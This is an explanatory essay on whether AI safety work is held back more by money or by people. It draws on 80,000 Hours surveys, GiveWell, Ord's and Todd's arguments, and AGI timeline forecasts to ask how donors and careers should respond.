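# Is AI safety short of money or short of people, and how does the answer depend on when AGI arrives?

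## What it means for a field to lack money or people

AI safety is research, policy work and supporting work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Since the mid-2010s, people who want the field to succeed have disagreed about whether it most lacks money to pay for the work or people who can do it. The answer matters for decisions about donations and careers. It depends partly on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

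Suppose a software engineer has saved $200,000 and could take a year off. She could give the money to a group that does safety research, spend the year doing research herself, or spend it recruiting, for instance by running an introductory course and helping the best students find jobs. People in the field use "direct work" for research or policy work on the problem itself, and "field-building" for recruiting, training and placing new people and building the organisations that employ them. If the engineer stayed in a well-paid job to donate much of her salary every year, she would be "earning to give". The choice depends heavily on her abilities and on what the field already has.

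### Funding-constrained and talent-constrained

A field is funding-constrained if more money would add more useful work than more people with the right skills would, and talent-constrained if the reverse is true. Both definitions depend on what the next dollar or the next person would add, not on how much the field already has. A field with a billion dollars is still funding-constrained if it has good projects that the billion doesn't cover, and a field with very little money can be talent-constrained if hardly anyone knows how to do the work.

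The standard example comes from Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary for the movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Two organisations each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and can't afford to hire the several able people who have asked it for jobs. If the engineer gives her $200,000 to B, it can hire someone, whereas A would just have a larger bank balance. Most real organisations fall somewhere between the two.

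Benjamin Todd proposed a more exact test in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice, now mostly about AI. Todd defined a cause as lacking a particular type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. Money can always buy labour at some rate, but the rate is bad in a cause that lacks talent, because employers would have to pay unusually high salaries or wait years for people to train. Todd suggested estimating the rate by asking a field's leaders how much money they would give up for a particular hire.

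One objection, which Vipul Naik raised in 2014, is that Organisation A may not be paying enough. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (2018) replies partly with arithmetic. Suppose ten people earn the same salary and the employer has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. If fairness means giving everyone the rise, the eleventh person costs 1.1 salaries plus a tenth of a salary for each of the other ten, or about double the original salary. Raising pay is therefore expensive, but it can still be worthwhile. An employer with $5 million and nothing else to spend it on might reasonably pay double, and 80,000 Hours accepts that an organisation short of people for a role should seriously consider raising pay. The objection is weaker for a whole field. Higher pay can move an experienced researcher from one safety group to another, but the field gains a researcher only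 when higher pay draws someone in from outside, and that person may need years to learn the work.

Several organisations told 80,000 Hours in its 2018 survey that neither money nor hiring was holding them back. Such an organisation might instead lack managers, or a clear idea of what to do next. Another could be short of both money and people, if its plan is easy to expand but needs many expensive staff with a rare skill.

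### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A research group has ten mentors, senior researchers who cost $250,000 a year each. A mentor can supervise three juniors, who cost $150,000 each. Plenty of juniors want jobs, and a junior without a mentor gets nothing useful done. With *M* mentors and a yearly budget of *B* dollars, the number of juniors the group can usefully employ is

*J* = min( 3*M*, (*B* − 250,000*M*) / 150,000 )

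rounded down, which is the smaller of the number it can supervise and the number it can pay.

| Yearly budget | Juniors it can pay | Juniors it can supervise | Juniors employed | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.25 million | 25 | 30 | 25 | none |
| $7 million | 30 | 30 | 30 | none |
| $8 million | 36 | 30 | 30 | $1 million |

With $6.25 million, the group spends $2.5 million on mentors and the other $3.75 million on 25 juniors. Five places stay empty for lack of money. The engineer's $200,000 would fill one of them and leave $50,000 towards the next. At $7 million all thirty places are full, and more money adds nothing until the group finds another mentor.

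If an eleventh mentor becomes available when the budget is $8 million, the group can use $700,000 of its unspent million to hire the mentor and three more juniors. If the budget is $6.25 million, the new mentor's salary has to come out of the money for juniors, and the group drops from 25 juniors to 23. The same person is worth far more to the richer group. Money and people are what economists call complements here, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, so "money or people?" can be a misleading question. Often the useful thing to add is a mentor together with the $700,000 that a full team costs.

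The limit also moves easily, so any claim about what the field lacks needs a date. A 12% increase in the group's $6.25 million budget, which a single large grant could provide, would be enough to stop money being the limit. Losing two mentors would have the same effect. Something like this happens in practice. In 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had drawn so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

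At $8 million the group is talent-constrained by any of the definitions above, but a hundred more applications from juniors would not help it. It can be true that AI safety is desperate for talent even when capable graduates apply and are rejected. For this reason, 80,000 Hours came to regard the general phrase "talent constraint" as a mistake and recommended naming the skills instead. For AI it listed machine-learning researchers able to do field-defining work, people who can run small nonprofits, researchers who can clarify confused questions of strategy, and people with the policy experience to hold influential posts in government. A talent gap may even be evidence that most people can't help, since employers struggle to hire when the people they need are rare.

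The value of the engineer's three options therefore depends on the state of the group. At $8 million, she would add nothing by donating, by doing a year of research as a junior, or by spending the year recruiting students. But if she spent the year persuading one experienced researcher to switch fields, she would add four people. At $6.25 million, the donation is the option that helps.

In real groups, the limit is less sharp. A fourth junior gets less of the mentor's attention but still gets some, and some juniors manage well alone. Spare money can pay for computing power, or for an office manager who frees up the mentors' time. Each extra dollar then buys less than the one before, up to a certain level. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* records that an organisation past that level is said to have no more "room for more funding". But the basic limit is real. MATS, a nonprofit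 that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even where there is money for more.

### Absorptive capacity

The example leaves out time. A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money, or how many extra people, it can use well within a given period. The group above can use very little of either in a month, but after ten years some of its juniors will have become mentors, and the limit of thirty will no longer apply.

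The best account of why this is slow comes from outside AI. GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013) explains why the charity evaluator didn't just hire more people, though it had the money. Hiring takes up senior staff's time before it produces any work. Someone senior has to work out what the job consists of (usually by doing it), find a candidate, train them, and check their work closely until others can rely on it. GiveWell found that growing its staff often lowered its output in the short term. It could take six to twelve months or more from the start of a search to the new person's first day. GiveWell had much less trouble buying work that was easy to specify and check, such as bookkeeping and simple web development. This account comes from one small organisation and includes little data, but AI safety research looks much more like GiveWell's research than like its bookkeeping.

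GiveWell decided how hard to recruit based on the money it expected over the next several years, and it valued a donation it could count on being repeated far more than one it couldn't predict. A single gift of $200,000 may cover a junior employee's salary for a year without giving a group enough confidence to offer a permanent job.

### AGI timelines and why the date matters

If building capacity takes years, the time left before AGI arrives matters. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the arrival date. People often quote only the median, the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, but the spread around it can matter as much. Timelines are "short" when most of the probability lies within the next few years.

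The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in April and May 2026, the median AI expert on its panel saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though only roughly, because the figures are medians of separate answers. The threshold for AGI was demanding: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

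Others expect much faster progress. In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first "general AI system", by the site's own criteria, was November 2030. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, one of three forecasters gave a 60% chance that what the group calls an Automated Coder would exist by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. This is a lower bar than AGI, and the forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

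These forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds. The expert panel may also underestimate the pace of AI progress, at least in the near term. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours, and a new model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

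For someone choosing what to do, the useful number is the probability that the forecast milestone arrives after their project begins to produce results. Suppose a student starts training now and will be ready to lead a team in January 2030. The AI Futures forecast just quoted gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives before then. On the expert panel's figures, the student probably has well over a decade of work ahead before AGI. Work done after AGI may still matter, and 80,000 Hours believes that many careers will stay relevant well past that kind of threshold, but most of the argument about timelines concerns what people can do before AGI.

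Training someone for AI safety work can take more than a year. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 programme closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts on 19 January 2027. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a main programme of ten to twelve weeks, with at least an hour a week with a mentor, and an extension of six to twelve months for some fellows. Someone who applied in September 2026 and completed both would finish between about late 2027 and spring 2028, and would then start looking for a job. The training also requires money, including a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing for each fellow. Founding a new organisation takes even longer, because it needs a founder before it can start hiring.

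A grant to an existing team can turn into work within months, though how soon depends on the funder. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving find, assess and recommend the projects. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on public figures and partly on guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025.

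The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in the same year. Its 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November, so applicants had to wait months for any money. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, from $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and the engineer's savings would cover one of the largest.

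These organisations are connected. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and has also funded MATS, as has the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When a career adviser, a training programme and a funder all report the same shortage, they are partly drawing on the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

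## 2014 to 2020: the case for recruiting first and the claim that talent was scarce

Two early answers to the question of money or people came from the effective altruism (EA) movement. In 2014, Toby Ord argued that recruiting should come before specialised research, because most of the risk probably lay decades ahead. In 2015, Benjamin Todd argued that money was growing faster than the supply of people able to use it. Both thought more people should build skills, but they disagreed, at least implicitly, about whether those people should start research straight away.

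### Ord's argument from timing

Ord, a philosopher, wrote his essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. In it, he asked when an hour of labour does most to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI wasn't the largest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work without her. She wouldn't be to blame, but she would have achieved more by working later, with better information.

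Four other effects favour acting early. Course setting means noticing that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability, such as a degree taken at the start of a career, or a change that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but Ord expected recruiting to do much better, with double-digit yearly growth until the movement had reached the people most easily interested in it. Serial depth applies to research done in stages, where each stage must be finished before the next can start. If there are many stages, the work has to start early however many people are available at the end. Ord was least sure about this effect, since the business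 examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come first and most specialised research later. He thought it plausible that specialised research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to later research, recruiting in 2014 was about a hundred times as valuable as research in 2014. Both figures are Ord's guesses and weren't derived from data.

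Ord also counted money and earning potential among the general-purpose resources worth building up early, because their owners can decide later what to spend them on, so the essay doesn't argue for people over money. By this reasoning, our software engineer with $200,000 could sensibly have invested her savings or recruited people, but she shouldn't have spent 2014 on a narrow technical problem unless the research served another purpose. Ord allowed that early research might show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the field, or give a young movement something concrete to rally round.

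The strength of this argument depends on when AGI arrives. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among a subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050. Ord inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

The benefit of recruiting early depends on how many years the movement has to grow. Ord suggested that an hour spent on building the movement early could well produce a hundred extra hours later. If the movement grows by 20% a year (a figure chosen here for illustration), one hour becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, close to Ord's figure, but only about six after ten years and two and a half after five. Nearsightedness also becomes less of a problem as AGI approaches, because researchers can study systems much like the ones they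 need to make safe. Short timelines therefore weaken both parts of the argument for recruiting first. Ord returned to the question of timelines in 2026.

Even in 2014, the medians supported a slightly weaker conclusion than the one Ord drew. A median of 2040 leaves an even chance that AI arrives earlier. If it arrived in, say, 2025, a movement that had put off nearly all its research would have little to offer, so it was worth having some people do research early.

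### Todd's case that talent was scarce

The argument in Todd's November 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, the source of the earlier definition of a talent gap, doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Todd thought that effective altruism had begun by asking how to spend money well, so it had looked for funding gaps and found them. He thought that if its founders had asked which job a talented young person should take, they might have chosen different causes.

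The evidence was mostly testimony. Most organisations that did research on priorities or built the movement told 80,000 Hours that they found hiring harder than fundraising. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much yearly funding they would trade for one especially good researcher, the lowest answer was about £100,000 and two were in the millions. Todd made an exception for charities working against factory farming, which had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but too little money to hire them.

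On AI safety, Todd could point to the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had just won large academic grants and might not be able to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Coefficient Giving had added $1 million, which was all it thought necessary to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy people who wanted to pay for safety research but saw too few researchers to fund. Some potential donors worried instead that nobody could make progress on the problem, and were waiting for somebody to show otherwise.

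Todd argued in a footnote that funders couldn't simply use this money to hire computer scientists, because they would struggle to supervise them. The questions were vague, and a funder couldn't easily tell from day to day whether the research was going well. Researchers who didn't care about existential risk would have trouble guessing which lines of work mattered. A funder therefore had to find people who shared its aims, and once those ran out it had to pay far more for the same progress or stop. This explains well why money and people weren't interchangeable in 2015, when AI safety had few well-defined problems. The argument is weaker where a funder can specify a task and check the result.

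Todd expected the imbalance to get worse over the next two to five years. Many people who were earning to give had only just started their careers, and he estimated that their donations would rise about tenfold in a couple of years. Coefficient Giving might eventually give away $8 billion. A 5% return on that is $400 million a year, so the funder would have to give more than that each year to shrink its fund, and it was then giving tens of millions. Todd knew of nothing that would increase the number of capable workers as quickly.

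The part about individual donors looks too optimistic given the figures in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). In 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people who were earning to give and supported the movement's own organisations about their plans. With updates a year later, they were giving a total of $11.1 million a year and expected to give $38.7 million a year in five years. That is growth of 28% a year, and a tenfold rise at that rate would take more than nine years. Many of the organisations' budgets had been growing by over 50% a year, and 80,000 Hours warned that they could run short of money unless they found new donors. The 22 donors were a narrow group, though, and the forecast about Coefficient Giving held up better.

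Todd concluded that too many people were aiming to earn to give. A recent post on the movement's online forum had argued that 50–80% of members should do it, using the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of staff and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked that charity because it lacked money. If the post had started from the Future of Humanity Institute, it would have reached the opposite conclusion. Todd still recommended earning to give for several kinds of people, including those with an excellent chance of very high pay, those who couldn't yet decide which cause to support, and those who would commit only part of their time or income.

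Todd wanted more people in AI safety research as soon as they had the skills, whereas Ord thought most of that research should wait. Todd had a stake in the answer, because the article named 80,000 Hours as an organisation that could help to close talent gaps. That was a reason to ask employers directly, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What employers said

80,000 Hours first surveyed organisations in the effective altruism movement in August 2016. Ten of the 16 surveyed wanted generalist researchers, according to its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017). The larger surveys of 2017 and 2018 reached 38 and 37 people, mostly senior staff of organisations that effective altruists had founded. Most respondents answered at an annual invitation-only meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California.

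Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how much a shortage of talent and a shortage of funding each held their organisation back. They also said how much money they would need today to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) compares the answers from the two years.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
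| Average rating for talent | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average rating for funding | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Sum for a senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Sum for a senior hire, average | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Sum for a junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Sum for a junior hire, average | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |

Leaders' answers to a third question in 2017 also suggested that they were limited more by people than by money, though the gap was smaller. On average, they thought that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 36% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let them do 48% more.

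Of the 56 people who received the 2019 survey, 33 answered it. Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, reported that the ratings of talent and funding constraints had changed very little since 2018. On the 2019 scale of 1 to 5, the 2018 averages would be 3.8 for talent and 2.5 for funding. The other constraint respondents mentioned most often was a lack of capacity to manage new staff and settle them in. One said that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better.

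None of these surveys was specifically about AI safety. In 2018, only five of the 37 respondents came from organisations devoted to AI: one each from OpenAI, DeepMind, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Others worked on AI among other things, at Coefficient Giving or the Future of Humanity Institute. A commenter on the *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* estimated that about half of the 2019 respondents were based in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and listed several organisations that seemed to be missing. The organisers agreed that the event leaned towards people concerned with the long-term future. That matters less for AI safety than for global poverty, but it means the respondents knew one another and had heard the same arguments.

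The 2018 survey asked one question directly about AI, which was how much Coefficient Giving should pay to add a person to the movement who could get a particular job. The median answer was $2.5 million for someone able to do technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and $1.43 million for someone who could join an AI strategy team. Only 18 people answered, and they may have had quite different ideas of what Coefficient Giving would otherwise do with the money.

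### Why the sums are hard to interpret

A median of $450,000 over three years is $150,000 a year. At face value, this means a typical junior employee who could donate less than that each year from another job would do more for the organisation by staying. Readers understandably took this as strong evidence for direct work. But 80,000 Hours had already advised readers in 2018 not to change their minds much because of the figures, and in May 2019 it published a longer explanation, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*

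The answers may be wrong. Most people gave them after a couple of minutes' thought, and some had seen the previous year's results, which could have nudged them towards high numbers. Losing a colleague is also easier to picture than everything a few million dollars could do. Respondents may also have forgotten that losing an employee frees up a manager's time. Other errors would make the answers too low, such as overlooking that a junior employee may later become a manager who makes further hiring possible.

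If the answers are right, they might reflect real differences between candidates. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with three possible hires who would each take up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Their work is worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000, so after subtracting the manager's time, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first produces 36% more than the second but adds five times as much value for the employer. An organisation could therefore value its last hire very highly and still turn down the next applicant.

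A high sum may also reflect how little an organisation needs money more than how much it needs people. If it can raise whatever it needs from its usual funders, an extra million dollars is worth little to it, so it will ask for many millions before giving up an employee, even one who isn't unusually productive. In principle, respondents should have considered passing the money on to a group that needed it, but the question didn't prompt them to. Of the explanations, this one does the most to undermine the sums as a guide for donors, because they can always give to another organisation.

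Finally, the question was about keeping an employee rather than finding one. Someone already recruited and trained is worth more than a stranger by the cost of that process. The wording also changed between the surveys. The 2017 question was about a recent hire not having been available for a further three years, and the 2018 question was about that person having to stop working. The 2018 wording sounds more like losing a trained colleague, so the change could explain some of the rise in the medians.

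80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question in which a genie offers the respondent either a new applicant or a sum of money for whichever organisations the respondent chooses. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire seemed to be. This question would keep easy fundraising and sunk hiring costs from affecting the answers. The published sums are mainly useful to people who already work at one of these organisations and are thinking of leaving to earn money to donate to it.

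The 2018 survey also asked respondents to consider their last good hire and say how many years they would wait to get two such people instead of one. The median answer was two years, which implies a yearly discount rate *r* of about 41%, since (1 + *r*)² = 2. For donations, the median rate was only 16%. At 41% a year, the hundred future hours in Ord's example would be worth no more than one hour today if they arrived about 13 years later. Ord was thinking of gains spread over 25 to 35 years, so an employer with this rate would have rejected much of the case for recruiting first. Employers who said they lacked people also seemed very impatient to have them, though 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the answers, partly because some respondents saw no use for a second person with the same skills.

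### Objections

One complaint was that a single verdict for the whole movement made no sense. *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, a forum essay in circulation by May 2018, estimated that global poverty needed about ten more people and $86 million, the amount 1,720 people would give if each donated half of a $100,000 salary. It estimated that AI safety needed about 50 people and very little money, since many projects were turning even large funders away. The essay described the figure of 50 as especially uncertain, and a commenter pointed out that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked on AI among other risks, was short of money.

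Todd replied in the comments that each cause does have its own needs. When 80,000 Hours called the movement talent-constrained, it meant that people who shared its view of which causes mattered most could usually do more through direct work than by earning to give. For AI safety, the objection supports Todd's original claim. Another commenter noted that a gap of 50 people was enormous if the field had only about 50.

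Animal charities are a more awkward case for anyone planning a career, because their main shortage changed in about two years, less time than most degrees take. Todd had called them short of money in 2015. By September 2017, Lewis Bollard, who ran Coefficient Giving's grants for farm animals, thought they lacked people more than money, largely because Coefficient Giving had started funding them.

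In 2014, Vipul Naik objected that an employer who can't find staff may not be paying enough. 80,000 Hours put this to respondents in the 2017 survey, and their answers varied widely. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. Some faced limits set by their institutions, and one thought that qualified people "just don't really exist". Others suggested ways to spend money on talent, such as paid training programmes, endowed university posts, or bounties for referrals. These answers suggest that money could bring in more people if it were spent early enough.

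Direct evidence on pay was poor. In *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, a founder of Charity Science, a group that starts poverty charities, said the group had tried salaries between $10,000 and $50,000 without any improvement in the applicants it wanted. Questioning revealed that it had never advertised a $50,000 salary and had instead asked candidates at late interviews what they hoped to earn. Commenters objected that people who needed more would not have applied, especially as the charity's founders were known for living on very little. One American reader would have taken such a salary as a sign that the employer undervalued them or was about to run out of money.

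So Naik's objection holds in part. Charity Science never ran the test that would have resolved it, and 80,000 Hours reported that salaries in the movement rose after 2015, with some benefit. In AI safety, though, higher pay would not have solved the problem Todd described, because it attracts more applicants without helping a funder tell which of them will choose useful research questions.

The angriest objections came from people who had believed the claim and then couldn't get a job. A commenter on the *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018) wrote that organisations needed talent but many members of the movement couldn't get hired by them, and called this the "EA talent paradox". *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020) was a critique by someone who had spent a year studying data science and was about to retrain again for research when the evidence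 for the claim began to look doubtful. It collected examples of jobs that drew many applicants. In 2018, Coefficient Giving set out to hire five generalist researchers. More than a hundred applicants had strong CVs and seemed to share its aims. It interviewed 59 people, offered 17 a three-month trial and hired five. The Effective Altruism Foundation got 66 applications in two weeks for two jobs.

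The same critique gives an example from AI policy. In September 2017, Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that most AI policy research had to wait for "disentanglement research", which would sort out what questions the field should ask. The field urgently needed a few people who could do this work, but until it was done, others, even extremely talented ones, would struggle to contribute directly.

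Todd responded in a podcast, Koehler, Todd and colleagues' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020). Coefficient Giving had tried out about a dozen people and, with billions of dollars, could easily have paid for a sixth researcher. It hired only five, which suggested to Todd that it still lacked people who could do the job well without much training. This is plausible, but a shortage of assessors could also explain it. The manager of the hiring round said that in most cases it took about two months of a trial to judge who would be a good fit. An employer that needs that long for each candidate may turn away people who would have been excellent.

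### From "talent" to particular skills

80,000 Hours had by then conceded that its wording was partly to blame. In a November 2018 clarification, it recommended naming particular skills and added that someone who can't get a job may be very talented in other ways. In April 2019, it put notices on the 2015 article and the surveys, warning that they could mislead if read in isolation.

In the clarification, 80,000 Hours also explained that a talent shortage didn't mean most applicants would get jobs. It said typical application processes accept 1% to 10% of applicants. Even an organisation three times as keen to hire would accept only 3% to 30%, so most applicants would still be rejected. Employers also usually describe their needs over the next year or so, while someone choosing what to study should consider the next five to 20 years. 80,000 Hours continued to recommend earning to give as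 a high-impact option for people whose skills didn't match the gaps.

In the 2020 podcast, Todd described the movement's history in stages. Around 2012 it lacked money. 80,000 Hours at first paid salaries of about £15,000, so another $100,000 could have covered four of them. After large funders arrived, the movement lacked capable people in general. By 2020 it lacked specialists, managers, and ways to vet and train the many people who were interested, and getting a job was perhaps slightly harder for new graduates than in 2016. Todd guessed that the number of committed people was growing by about 30% a year, which would nearly triple it in four years and roughly fits Ord's forecast of double-digit growth. The number of people had probably caught up somewhat with the money, but Todd admitted he had no great data, and he gave firmer estimates of both only in 2021.

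AI safety was still the clearest case of a talent shortage. DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits had money for more researchers, and Todd thought anyone above a certain level of skill could usually find work. Koehler suggested that urgency was part of the reason, because with unlimited time a funder could pay to get people interested and train them as researchers. Todd agreed that mismatches between money and people get larger as time gets shorter. Short timelines therefore make existing researchers more valuable but leave less time to recruit and train new ones.

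### Replaceability

A shortage of people matters to an individual only if taking a job changes what gets done. Early effective altruists often argued that taking a charity job didn't, because someone similar would otherwise fill it. The next person in line for a banking job, however, would probably keep the salary rather than donate it. This "replaceability" argument favoured earning to give, and Koehler and colleagues devoted much of the 2020 podcast to it.

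Todd defined a replaceability factor as a person's actual impact divided by their apparent impact, so a low factor means that someone is easy to replace. If a doctor saves 100 lives, but 90 of those patients would have survived without that doctor, the factor is 10%. The factor depends partly on diminishing returns, since an extra doctor treats less urgent cases than the average doctor, and partly on whether an extra applicant leads employers to hire more people overall.

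Todd had two replies to the extreme version of the argument. First, the person who gets the job may be much better than the runner-up, even when hundreds have applied. If a few people are far more able than the rest, the gaps between the best candidates are larger than those between candidates in the middle. Second, a runner-up who cares about the same problem will do something else useful.

Suppose the successful candidate would produce 100 units of useful work and the runner-up 50. The candidate adds 50 by taking the job. If the runner-up then does 30 units of good work elsewhere, the total gain is 80. The candidate's net impact is that gain minus whatever they could have achieved in another career. Todd guessed that such corrections often cut the estimate of a person's impact by about half, and thought them less important than choosing an effective organisation and a job that suits one's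 abilities.

Koehler objected that if a field has only a hundred good jobs, the runner-up for the last one has nowhere useful to go, and the gain falls back to 50. Todd accepted this, adding that the runner-up could at least earn to give. Replaceability therefore depends on which resource is scarce. In 2020, a researcher good enough for any of several well-funded AI safety teams left a real gap by going into finance. Earning to give was a much stronger option for a new graduate competing with dozens of similar applicants for a single training place.

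## 2021 to 2022: models of how fast to spend before AGI

By July 2021, effective altruism's funding had again outgrown its supply of people. Technology shares had soared, and the founders of FTX, a new cryptocurrency exchange, had become billionaires who planned to give much of their wealth to the movement's causes. Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion and were spending about $420 million a year. If AGI might arrive within a few decades, that rate of spending could be much too slow. In 2021 and 2022, several people built mathematical models to work out how fast donors should spend.

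### Todd's estimates

About 85% of the $46 billion came from two sources. Todd counted $22.5 billion from Good Ventures, assuming Moskovitz would give away 90% of a $25 billion fortune, and $16.5 billion from the FTX team. All other donors accounted for about $7 billion. Todd produced most of these figures from memory and warned that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. FTX collapsed in November 2022, eliminating more than a third of the total.

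Todd estimated that the total was about $10 billion in 2015 and had grown by 37% a year since then. That rate assumes five years of growth. The real gap was closer to six years, which makes the same 4.6-fold rise about 29% a year. At either rate, the money had grown faster than spending, which had risen by about 21% a year. The $420 million spending estimate was older, from early 2020, and about 60% of that money came through Coefficient Giving. The $420 million is roughly 0.9% of $46 billion, though Todd described it as just over 1%.

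Todd based his count of people on work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had used the movement's 2019 survey to estimate the size of the whole community. Respondents rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6,500 people were active members, meaning they would rate themselves at least 3, with a 90% range of 4,700 to 10,000. About 2,300 of them were highly engaged, meaning they would choose 4 or 5. Applying the same method to the 2020 survey suggested growth of 14%, to 7,400 active members, including 2,600 highly engaged ones. New members often take several years to show up in the survey, so the method may miss recent growth, but Todd also saw a reasonable chance that the community hadn't grown at all in 2020.

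Todd used rounded, partly invented numbers to show how money could outrun people.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income from the money at 2% | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Income left over | $125 million | $775 million |

Donors could still use the leftover income to hire people outside the movement, such as academics, or save it for later. Todd worried that they would miss projects that needed people who shared their aims. The estimates cover all of effective altruism, but Todd thought the surplus was largest in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, and in building the movement.

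Todd most wanted people who could think of large projects, run them, or decide which ones to fund. 80,000 Hours published his guess that one more such person was worth as much as a donor giving at least $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. Jobs were still hard to get. Todd counted about 40 suitable openings on the 80,000 Hours job board over two months, or 240 a year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members looking for such work. FTX was a major success for earning to give, but Todd concluded that earning to give had become less valuable for the next person to try it.

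At a gathering of the movement's leaders in 2020, the median respondent thought donors should give away 3% of their capital each year, about three times the rate implied by Todd's figures. Todd considered this a weak argument for giving more now, because the right rate depended so much on the quality of the available projects. Coefficient Giving had deliberately held its grants roughly level for several years after 2017 while it reviewed its progress and built up its staff. A low spending rate could therefore reflect a decision to wait or a lack of people able to spend the money well.

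### The case for waiting

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made the main case for spending slowly, which he called patient philanthropy. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, he told Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) that invested money grows and that later donors will know more about how to use it. He thought these benefits outweighed the risks, such as losing the fund or having its managers drift from its purpose.

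The argument for delaying spending is strongest for a donor who cares about the future more than other donors do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models donors who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. In an extreme case, patient donors would invest for centuries.

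This plan could fail because AGI might arrive before the money is spent. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a later restatement of the argument, has no simple model for donations that reduce existential risk, because nobody knows how the cost of reducing that risk changes over time.

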